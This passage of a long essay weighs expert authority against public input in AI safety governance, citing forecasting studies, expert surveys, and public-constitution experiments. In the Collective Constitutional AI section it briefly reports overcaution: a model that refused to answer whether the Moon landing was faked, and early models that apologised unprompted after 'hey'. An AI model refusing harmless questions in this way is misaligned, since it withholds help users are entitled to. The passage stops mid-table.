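1. Questions about AI safety have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
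3. Outsiders can identify those people.
4. Shared interests or a shared outlook do not distort those people's judgement.
5. Knowing better gives someone the right to decide.

Most people already accept that engineers should decide how much weight a bridge can carry, without putting it to a vote of residents. Engineers have seen many bridges stand and a few fall, and they broadly agree on why. AI safety, by contrast, is a young field whose members disagree about a great deal, and the disaster that worries many of them most has never happened.

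### How much evidence is enough

Some questions about AI safety have right answers. One is whether a model can find a certain flaw in a bank's software, and testing the model is a better way to find out than guessing. Whether to release the model is partly a question about values, because it depends on how bad a robbery would be compared with the good the model might do. This suggests a tidy division of labour in which experts establish the facts and leave the value judgments to others.

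The argument from inductive risk makes that division harder to draw. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

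In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to the choices scientists make before reaching a conclusion, such as which methods to use and how to classify ambiguous observations. These choices make some errors more likely than others. In one of her examples, pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which showed cancer. Similarly, when a model produces half-correct instructions for growing a virus, an evaluator has to decide whether to count the answer as dangerous, which risks a false alarm, or as harmless, which risks missing a real danger.

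Suppose two experts agree that releasing a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a benefit of 2 units. They disagree only about how bad the disaster would be, which no experiment could measure. One counts it as a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. That is less than the benefit, and this expert approves the release. The other counts it as a loss of 5,000 units, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5. That is more than the benefit, and this expert refuses.

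They would also want different amounts of evidence. The expert who approved would accept any chance of disaster below 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%, while the one who refused would accept only a chance below 2 ÷ 5,000, or 0.04%. A rule of thumb in statistics is that a run of independent trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. If they could run realistic, independent trials of the release, the first expert would need about 1,500 without a failure and the second about 7,500. After 3,000 such trials, the first would call the release safe enough and the second would still want more evidence, though neither would have made a scientific mistake.

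The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, as a weather forecaster does when reporting a 30% chance of rain. This works well for the two experts, who could simply report 0.1%, but less well for the evaluator with the half-correct virus instructions, whose choice affects the probability before anyone reports it. Rudner had also anticipated the reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is.

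Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence to require but must never replace evidence, so wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. But an expert who calls a model "safe enough" is answering both a factual question about how risky it is and a moral question about whether that risk is acceptable, and has special training only in the factual one.

### The forecasting record

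Forecasts are a good test of whether specialists know better, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

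Some of the misses were large. Todd, who writes about AI and also made formal forecasts, was more bullish than most and still fell far short on two benchmarks:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
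| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and carry a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

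The scoring gives only modest support to the claim that experts know better. Many of the errors may share one cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's own early forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one, which Todd says is a big reason they were too slow. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, someone who guessed right on that one point would have scored well on a dozen questions. Most forecasters, of all kinds, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

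Other reviews have judged forecasters more favorably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers to a survey with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. They did badly on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at an earlier survey, in which 352 leading AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged about six years later that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". A similar population of researchers was then wrong by decades about mathematics, so a good record over one period of AI progress does not guarantee a good record over the next.

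All these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. They matter for safety because a regulator who expects a capability in 2054 will not prepare for it in 2026. But a forecast of when models will be able to attack a power grid does not establish how likely anyone is to use them that way, or whether the safeguards will hold. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, a decade without one will not show which was right.

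### How far safety researchers agree

When no event will settle a question, researchers often ask whether experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, and first had to measure how consistently people could. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the people in the other pair.

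Before discussion, agreement among the researchers was 53%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, but these supplied only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched them 60% of the time. The 77% measures agreement among experts on cases selected for being clear, and the experts could all be wrong about which research would have made AI safer.

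The study may also make experts look worse than they are. The researchers came from just two organisations, sometimes judged work outside their own specialities, and had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE*'s online announcement objected that six minutes was too short to form a considered opinion. A committee deciding whether a dangerous model may go on sale would presumably take longer.

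Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal. In another 20%, the text was confusing, the researchers were unsure how far a proposal had to answer the question put to it, or someone did not know of earlier work. Time and care could fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% came from different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. More careful reading would not resolve these disagreements, and the second kind is about priorities as much as facts.

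Surveys find similar divisions on larger questions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. AI safety specialists also disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more opposed it than the interviewer expected, and the interviewer found the field more split than outsiders might think.

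Experts can disagree even if some of them know the answer. A patient whose doctors disagree still has more reason to consult doctors than to consult a plumber. But if the choice of experts matters a great deal, "let the experts decide" is not a complete procedure.

### Recognising an expert

Outsiders have to choose among experts without knowing the subject themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has listed clues they can use, which include how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, interests and track record.

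A good record would have misled people here, even though it seems the best of these clues. In early 2025, anyone looking for forecasters with a proven record would naturally have picked the superforecasters, who turned out worst on AI. Distrust of people with a financial interest would have ruled out the company leaders, whose errors were small. The company leaders may have done well because they could see models that nobody else had seen, which is a reason to listen to them but also makes it hard for outsiders to correct them.

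Counting how many experts hold a view also has problems. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded by urging the world to take the experts' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that this made a divided community sound unanimous. They argue that the experts' disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mainly about history and less about how AI works. The experts make different assumptions about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate or level off.

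The futurist Ray Kurzweil starts from the exponential improvement of computer chips and arrives at a law of accelerating returns that covers the whole history of the universe. An engineer can check the claim about chips, but knowing how to train a neural network is little help in judging the broader law. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about the future of AI need a wider idea of expertise.

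They are persuasive about long-range predictions, but events can turn a dispute about outlook into one about evidence. When their paper appeared in January 2025, whether AI would soon produce new mathematics might have looked like a question of temperament, but 20 months later it had been answered. Historians would be good additions to a panel on the next 50 years of AI, but a panel judging whether a certain model can help someone make a pathogen would do better with more biologists.

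### A community with its own outlook

Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have learned from one another. If a hundred researchers reach a conclusion separately, their agreement is strong evidence for it, but less so if they have all read the same few books, taken the same career advice and applied to the same funders.

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that something like this has happened. They studied how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself, treating it as an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism (a movement to do good as effectively as possible), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of threats to humanity's existence.

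The study looks at four ways the community reproduces itself: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with the example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still reading the forums' papers in the evenings. The community also benefited from funding in 2022, when a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave grants to many of its organisations before the exchange went bankrupt. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, an official who consults all three may hear from the same community each time.

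That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on expert consensus, but it does not make the community's claims false, since people can arrive at true beliefs through a reading group. Newcomers to medicine also read the same textbooks, and this is not evidence against germ theory. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* also suggest that a shared culture has not produced uniform opinions. Medicine, however, can check what its textbooks say against what happens to patients, and AI safety has fewer ways of finding out that it is wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by building its own intellectual community outside academia, the field avoided some of the universities' problems and perhaps lost some of their strengths.

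A different complaint is that the community studies too narrow a range of harms. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that governments and companies were investing in AI safety research while major companies cut the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which looks at an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. For example, a diagnostic model might pass every laboratory test and still harm patients if the hospital that buys it dismisses the nurses who would have caught its mistakes. Nelson was a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November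 2023 meeting at Stanford, which Lazar helped organise, between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure this narrowness by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Most ethics papers (78%) mentioned harms with a direct effect on society, but only 11% of safety papers did. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and it was central to none of them.

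Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination, and safety research as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. The models put each paper into a single category, so a paper mainly about discrimination could hardly have counted as safety research. Silva and Oduro would answer that powerful institutions already use the word "safety" this way, and that this usage is what they object to. Most of the frameworks in which AI companies set their safety thresholds have no threshold for discriminatory harm, though Silva and Oduro note that Nvidia and Cohere make some provision for it.

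The argument is partly about what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which includes protection from discrimination in safety, with a California bill that used the word mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. Wang thinks the vagueness lets groups with different concerns work together, while others think it hides a real difference. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, calls it absurd to use the same term for threats to civilisation and the diversity of people in generated pictures.

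Solana is right that the two problems need different skills, and someone who can detect deception in a model may know nothing about discrimination in hiring. But this is also a reason not to hand all of safety to one group of specialists. Somebody has to divide money and attention between the problems, and neither group's training qualifies it to decide how much the other's problem matters.

### Norms for safety research

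Better research habits could answer some of these criticisms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims, with a scoring rubric that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code aims to let others, including the communities an AI system affects, inspect and challenge the evidence for a claim, but it would not certify any system as safe.

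In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. To the field's credit, nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, and only one person did the coding. Navaie has begun a larger study with a second coder. Even so, a field whose researchers rarely checked each other's work would struggle to discover a mistake they all shared.

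One of Navaie's principles is that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. This makes Rudner's point a rule, and someone must decide how severe a failure would be. The code would help a good deal with errors in research on the topics the community has chosen. It would help less with Lazar and Nelson's complaint, because researchers could replicate every paper on bioweapons and still have chosen to study bioweapons over hospitals.

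### From knowing better to being in charge

Estlund objects that even if all these difficulties disappeared, so that honest, unbiased specialists knew best and everyone could see it, their expertise would not give them a right to rule. A nutritionist at a dinner may know better than the other guests what each of them should eat, but this does not entitle the nutritionist to order for them.

Estlund allows that some people are wiser than others about politics, but he holds that those who rule need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. He developed part of this argument against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Education may well improve judgement, but educated people may also share biases, some perhaps not yet identified, that outweigh this benefit. Members of the public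 could likewise accept that AI safety researchers know far more about AI than they do and still reasonably worry about what else the researchers have in common, including who pays them.

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues, by contrast, that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers force high-stakes decisions on them, just as a defendant has a right not to be judged by a jury that ignored the evidence. If wrongly approving the release of an AI system could kill millions, a body that cannot understand the test results seems a poor choice to make that decision, however fairly its members were chosen.

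Both could be right. Brennan's argument can rule out a body that lacks expertise without giving experts the right to decide. Surgeons need training to be allowed to operate, but training does not permit them to operate on someone who refuses. Similarly, competence could be a condition for deciding about AI risks while the right to decide comes from elsewhere. Aviation regulators fit this pattern, since a legislature chose them because they know about aircraft, but they can give binding orders because the legislature empowered them to.

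In the example of the two experts who disagree about how bad a disaster would be, specialists could reasonably claim the final say on its 0.1% probability. But whether to count the harm as 1,000 or 5,000 depends on how much risk people are willing to bear for the benefits. If the experts settled that too, they would be choosing on behalf of people who never gave them that job.

### Panels that advise without deciding

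Two international bodies roughly follow Jeffrey's advice, with scientists reporting what they know and governments choosing what to do.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Participating governments and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Bengio and a team of independent writers control the content, so governments cannot remove text they dislike. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025.

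The writers deal with dissent mainly by describing it. In the first edition, they wrote that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. This was an honest account of what experts believed, but it ruled out too little to help an official decide whether to hurry. The writers cover labour markets, the environment and sexualised deepfakes as well as biological weapons and loss of control, a wider range than critics of the safety community might expect. But they still have to give some risks more space than others, and that choice depends partly on what they think matters.

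The report describes an "evidence dilemma" but does not recommend policies. Governments may adopt useless measures if they act before the evidence is clear, or act too late if they wait for it. This is a form of inductive risk, and the report leaves governments to decide which mistake they would rather make. An October 2025 update covered advances in models that reason at length before answering, and new difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI. The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India. The United States withheld its support from that edition.

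The United Nations has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The rules call for a balance of regions and sexes, allow at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest. Candidates applied through an open call, and the secretary-general proposed a list of members. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

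This procedure gives the panel a stronger claim to represent the world than a group that one chair assembled, but it does not make the members better scientists, and it exposes their selection to diplomacy. The rules seem to specify who may serve in much more detail than how members should settle disagreements. The panel must produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Assembly timed the first one for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it does not cover the limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

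Neither panel gives orders, so neither has to show that its members have a right to rule. They still have influence, because a risk that both panels describe as serious is harder for a government to ignore. But a government or an AI company can agree with every word of a report and do nothing. The panels leave open who should decide how much risk is acceptable. That question is more pressing for the expert groups that advise the European Union, because their drafts can become rules.

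## Letting the public decide

Experts can estimate the chance that a new model will cause a disaster, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should have to live with. Under democratic steering, the public makes that decision. The term covers arrangements ranging from a questionnaire to public ownership of a laboratory, which differ mainly in how much power they give the public.

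| Form | What the public does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Answers questions that someone else has written | Whoever commissioned the survey |
| Consultation | Makes proposals and comments | Whoever asked for them |
| Mini-public | Studies an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations | Usually whoever convened it |
| Binding vote | Chooses among options | The voters, within the options on the ballot |
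| Legislation | Elects people who write the rules | The legislature, within the constitution |
| Public ownership | Owns a laboratory or its resources through the state | Whoever the public appoints to run them |

The order is rough because the power transferred also depends on the subject. A binding vote on how a chatbot greets people would transfer less power than an advisory panel on autonomous weapons if the government usually listened to it. Most experiments with AI so far belong in the first three rows, and AI companies ran or paid for several of them. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) counts the processes that companies commission among the new tools of democratic governance, alongside those of governments and international bodies.

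### Ranking a chatbot's answers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts for which people might reasonably want different answers. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

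A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate the Model Spec's contribution a little, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data and it might have agreed with people fairly often without the document.

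OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested amendments and kept those that raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and wrote amendments by hand. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

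OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that changes to rules higher in its hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

OpenAI had a reason to keep the final decision. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, whereas its reviewers had to consider what would happen if millions of people received such answers, including mass manipulation and targeted political persuasion. This is a good argument for asking participants about those wider effects too, but a weaker one for letting a company decide about them alone. OpenAI itself wrote that larger changes would need more deliberation.

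The survey grew out of an earlier programme. In 2023 OpenAI invited teams to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and it gave $100,000 each to ten of nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams built tools for video discussions, crowdsourced audits of models and mathematical guarantees of representation. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reported that the teams soon found that opinions about AI could change from day to day. People with little access to digital technology were hard to reach, which tended to skew results towards people more optimistic about AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say*.

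Both findings weaken the case for basing lasting rules on one survey. To its credit, OpenAI never presented the grants as a replacement for government. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its original call for applicants, described the company's efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A consultation lets participants raise points that the organisers never thought of, as well as answer set questions as they would in a survey. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, used this approach to write rules for a chatbot in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. For each prompt, a grading model selects which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices become training data. Anthropic's employees wrote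 the usual constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) tested what would happen if members of the public wrote it.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in trials without this filter many participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The organisers expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But people who read about generative AI and discuss it are a narrower group than people who have heard of ChatGPT.

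The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person. They did not discuss anything with one another, so this was not a mini-public.

#### Who shaped the result

The organisers made many decisions and, unusually, published them. They wrote 21 statements to get people started, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. One of the rejected statements would have kept AI from people with criminal records. Most of this filtering was probably sensible, but it meant that participants could influence only the chatbot's manners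 and values and had no useful way to say that nobody should have the chatbot at all.

Next, the organisers chose among the 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, with nearly two thirds in the larger one. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though about 83% of all participants agreed with the first.

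The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the scoring rule is meant to stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But the rule protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If 10% of each group reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes.

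The organisers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They then admitted public statements, best first, until they had 95 as well. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and feared that training might fail with a very different one. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it meant that an existing company document determined how much of the public's input was included.

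A deeper problem is that a consensus rule discards the questions people disagree about. Under one rejected statement, AI would put the common good before individual preferences; under another, it would put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution has no rule on which should come first. People need an elaborate procedure to settle questions like this more than to agree that a chatbot should be honest, but the organisers left these trade-offs to the model.

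#### What changed in the model

The researchers trained two small models in the same way except for the constitution. About half the ideas in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models scored about equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while Anthropic's version refused to answer. Anthropic's earlier post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in harmlessness. The later paper reports a barely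 significant difference of 22 points on the Elo scale (used to rate chess players), apparently in favour of Anthropic's version. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

None of this shows that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. Training choices outside the constitution also influenced the models. Early versions of both replied to "hey" by apologizing for their harmful earlier answers, because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness. The engineers fixed this by changing that weighting, and no participant saw the decision.

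Anthropic kept the final say over its products. It did not adopt the public constitution, but it added one principle from the project to its Claude 3 models, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). That is more influence than most consultations have on a commercial product, but it is a small result from 38,252 votes.

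Anthropic has since moved towards experts. The current version of its constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the company's own intentions and calls itself "the final authority on our vision for Claude". ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reported that outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it. OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment, for example in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

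Both experiments covered what a chatbot should say, but not when a developer should stop training a model or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that their work could do harm by distracting people from public input into how AI companies are run. They also did not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public, let alone anyone else's. Americans cannot speak for people in Kenya or Japan who use the same model, and a survey that requires English, such as OpenAI's, still leaves out most people in those countries who don't read English.

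### Citizens who meet and discuss

Mini-publics are one reply to the objection that citizens know too little, because participants learn about the subject before judging it. In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a questionnaire before and after reading briefing material, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans or draw on a user's past conversations, provided that users know about it.

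This method, called deliberative polling, shows what people think after some study, but those who write the briefing and choose the experts can bias the result. Meta also chose the subject and was free to use or ignore the answers. An earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. Such exercises can therefore be run internationally, though this doesn't mean anyone has to act on the results.

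In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a series of "alignment assemblies", sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. From the volunteers, it selected a group of about 450 that resembled the population. They met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants favoured making online platforms verify their advertisers' identities and share liability for victims' losses. In July the parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties.

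Taiwan's assembly is the clearest case of a mini-public on AI that preceded binding rules. It is less clear how much the assembly caused them, since Taiwan had already begun tightening its rules for investment advertisements in 2023 and nearly everyone opposes fraud. A more divisive question would have been a harder test. The assembly did have an advantage over Meta's forums, because an elected parliament received its proposals and could impose them on companies that disliked them.

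In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) worries that company exercises can even obstruct real democratic control. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. Meta's bylaws for the board use the word "people" where they could have used "customers", and references to it as a "supreme court" suggest a constitution that nobody voted for. If the public believes an oversight body already exists, proposals for a genuine one may look redundant. He still wants developers to consult the people their systems affect, but to present this as a step towards democratic control rather than as democratic control itself.

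Legal force would make such bodies harder to ignore. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that participation needs "teeth", and that its advocates have paid too little attention to the legal and economic arrangements that would provide them.

### A binding vote with no clear winner

Even a binding vote leaves a lot of power with whoever writes its rules. From 2009 Facebook promised to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the results were binding only if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was less than 0.1% of Facebook's roughly one billion users, so the company went ahead with the changes.

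Higher turnout would not solve a more basic difficulty, which can arise even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a country has to choose between strict limits on powerful models, a licensing system, and open release, under which anyone may download and use them. Its voters fall into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Strict limits | Licensing | Open release |
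| Group 2 | Licensing | Open release | Strict limits |
| Group 3 | Open release | Strict limits | Licensing |

The third group could consist of small developers who think licensing would let companies with large legal departments dominate the market. If they can't have open release, they would rather have limits that apply to everyone than licensing.

The country compares the options two at a time. Strict limits beat licensing by two to one, with the support of groups 1 and 3. Licensing beats open release by the same margin, with the support of groups 1 and 2, and open release beats strict limits, again by two to one, with the support of groups 2 and 3. Because every option loses to another, the majority has no first choice.

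Whoever orders the votes can now decide the result, because the option left out of the first round always wins. If the chair first puts strict limits against licensing, strict limits win and then lose to open release. If the chair starts with licensing against open release, licensing wins and then loses to strict limits. If the chair starts with open release against strict limits, open release wins and then loses to licensing. In each case, the chair can truthfully report that two thirds of the voters chose the winner in the final round.

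The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, whose jury theorem some defenders of democracy rely on, knew about such cycles. They are not inevitable. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real opinions usually have more structure. If the third group had ranked licensing second, for example, licensing would have beaten both other options by two to one. If everyone orders the options the same way from strictest to loosest and prefers those closer to their own favourite, cycles cannot arise and the median voter's favourite wins.

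This is another point in favour of mini-publics. In a study of deliberative polls, the political theorist Christian List and colleagues found that discussion tends to bring people closer to agreeing on such a line, even if they still disagree about which point on it is best. A chair who controls the briefing material could also influence the line.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

It is natural to hope that a cleverer voting system would solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no system can solve it completely. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, and we want a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow asked for three more things:

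- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
- No single voter gets their way on every pair of options, whatever the others want.

Each condition seems modest, but no rule can satisfy all three and always produce a consistent ranking. Majority voting on pairs satisfies the three conditions but, as the cycle shows, does not always produce a consistent ranking.

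Systems that award points avoid cycles by giving up the second condition. Suppose 60 people rank strict limits first, licensing second and open release third, while 40 rank licensing first, open release second and strict limits third. A first place earns two points and a second place one. Licensing wins with 60 + 80 = 140 points, against 120 for strict limits and 40 for open release. If the 40 people instead rank strict limits second and open release third, strict limits gain 40 points and win by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about whether strict limits are better than licensing. The rule also rewards lying, because if those 40 people really prefer strict limits to open release, they can still get licensing, their first choice, by ranking open release second.

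A committee of three specialists, or a board of directors, could have the same three rankings and the same cycle, so none of this is a reason to favour experts over the public. Arrow's theorem also doesn't show how often these problems will occur. It does rule out the idea that a sufficiently neutral procedure could identify the will of the people and leave no choices to its designer.

The public constitution avoided voting cycles because participants approved or rejected each statement separately instead of ranking the statements against one another. This gave each statement a score, but it didn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflict.

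### Where these choices arise in building AI

A single vote on whether to allow an AI system would leave out most of the decisions that shape it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) matches the stages of AI development with problems from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many preferences into one decision.

| Stage | A question the public might answer | Kind of vote |
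|---|---|---|
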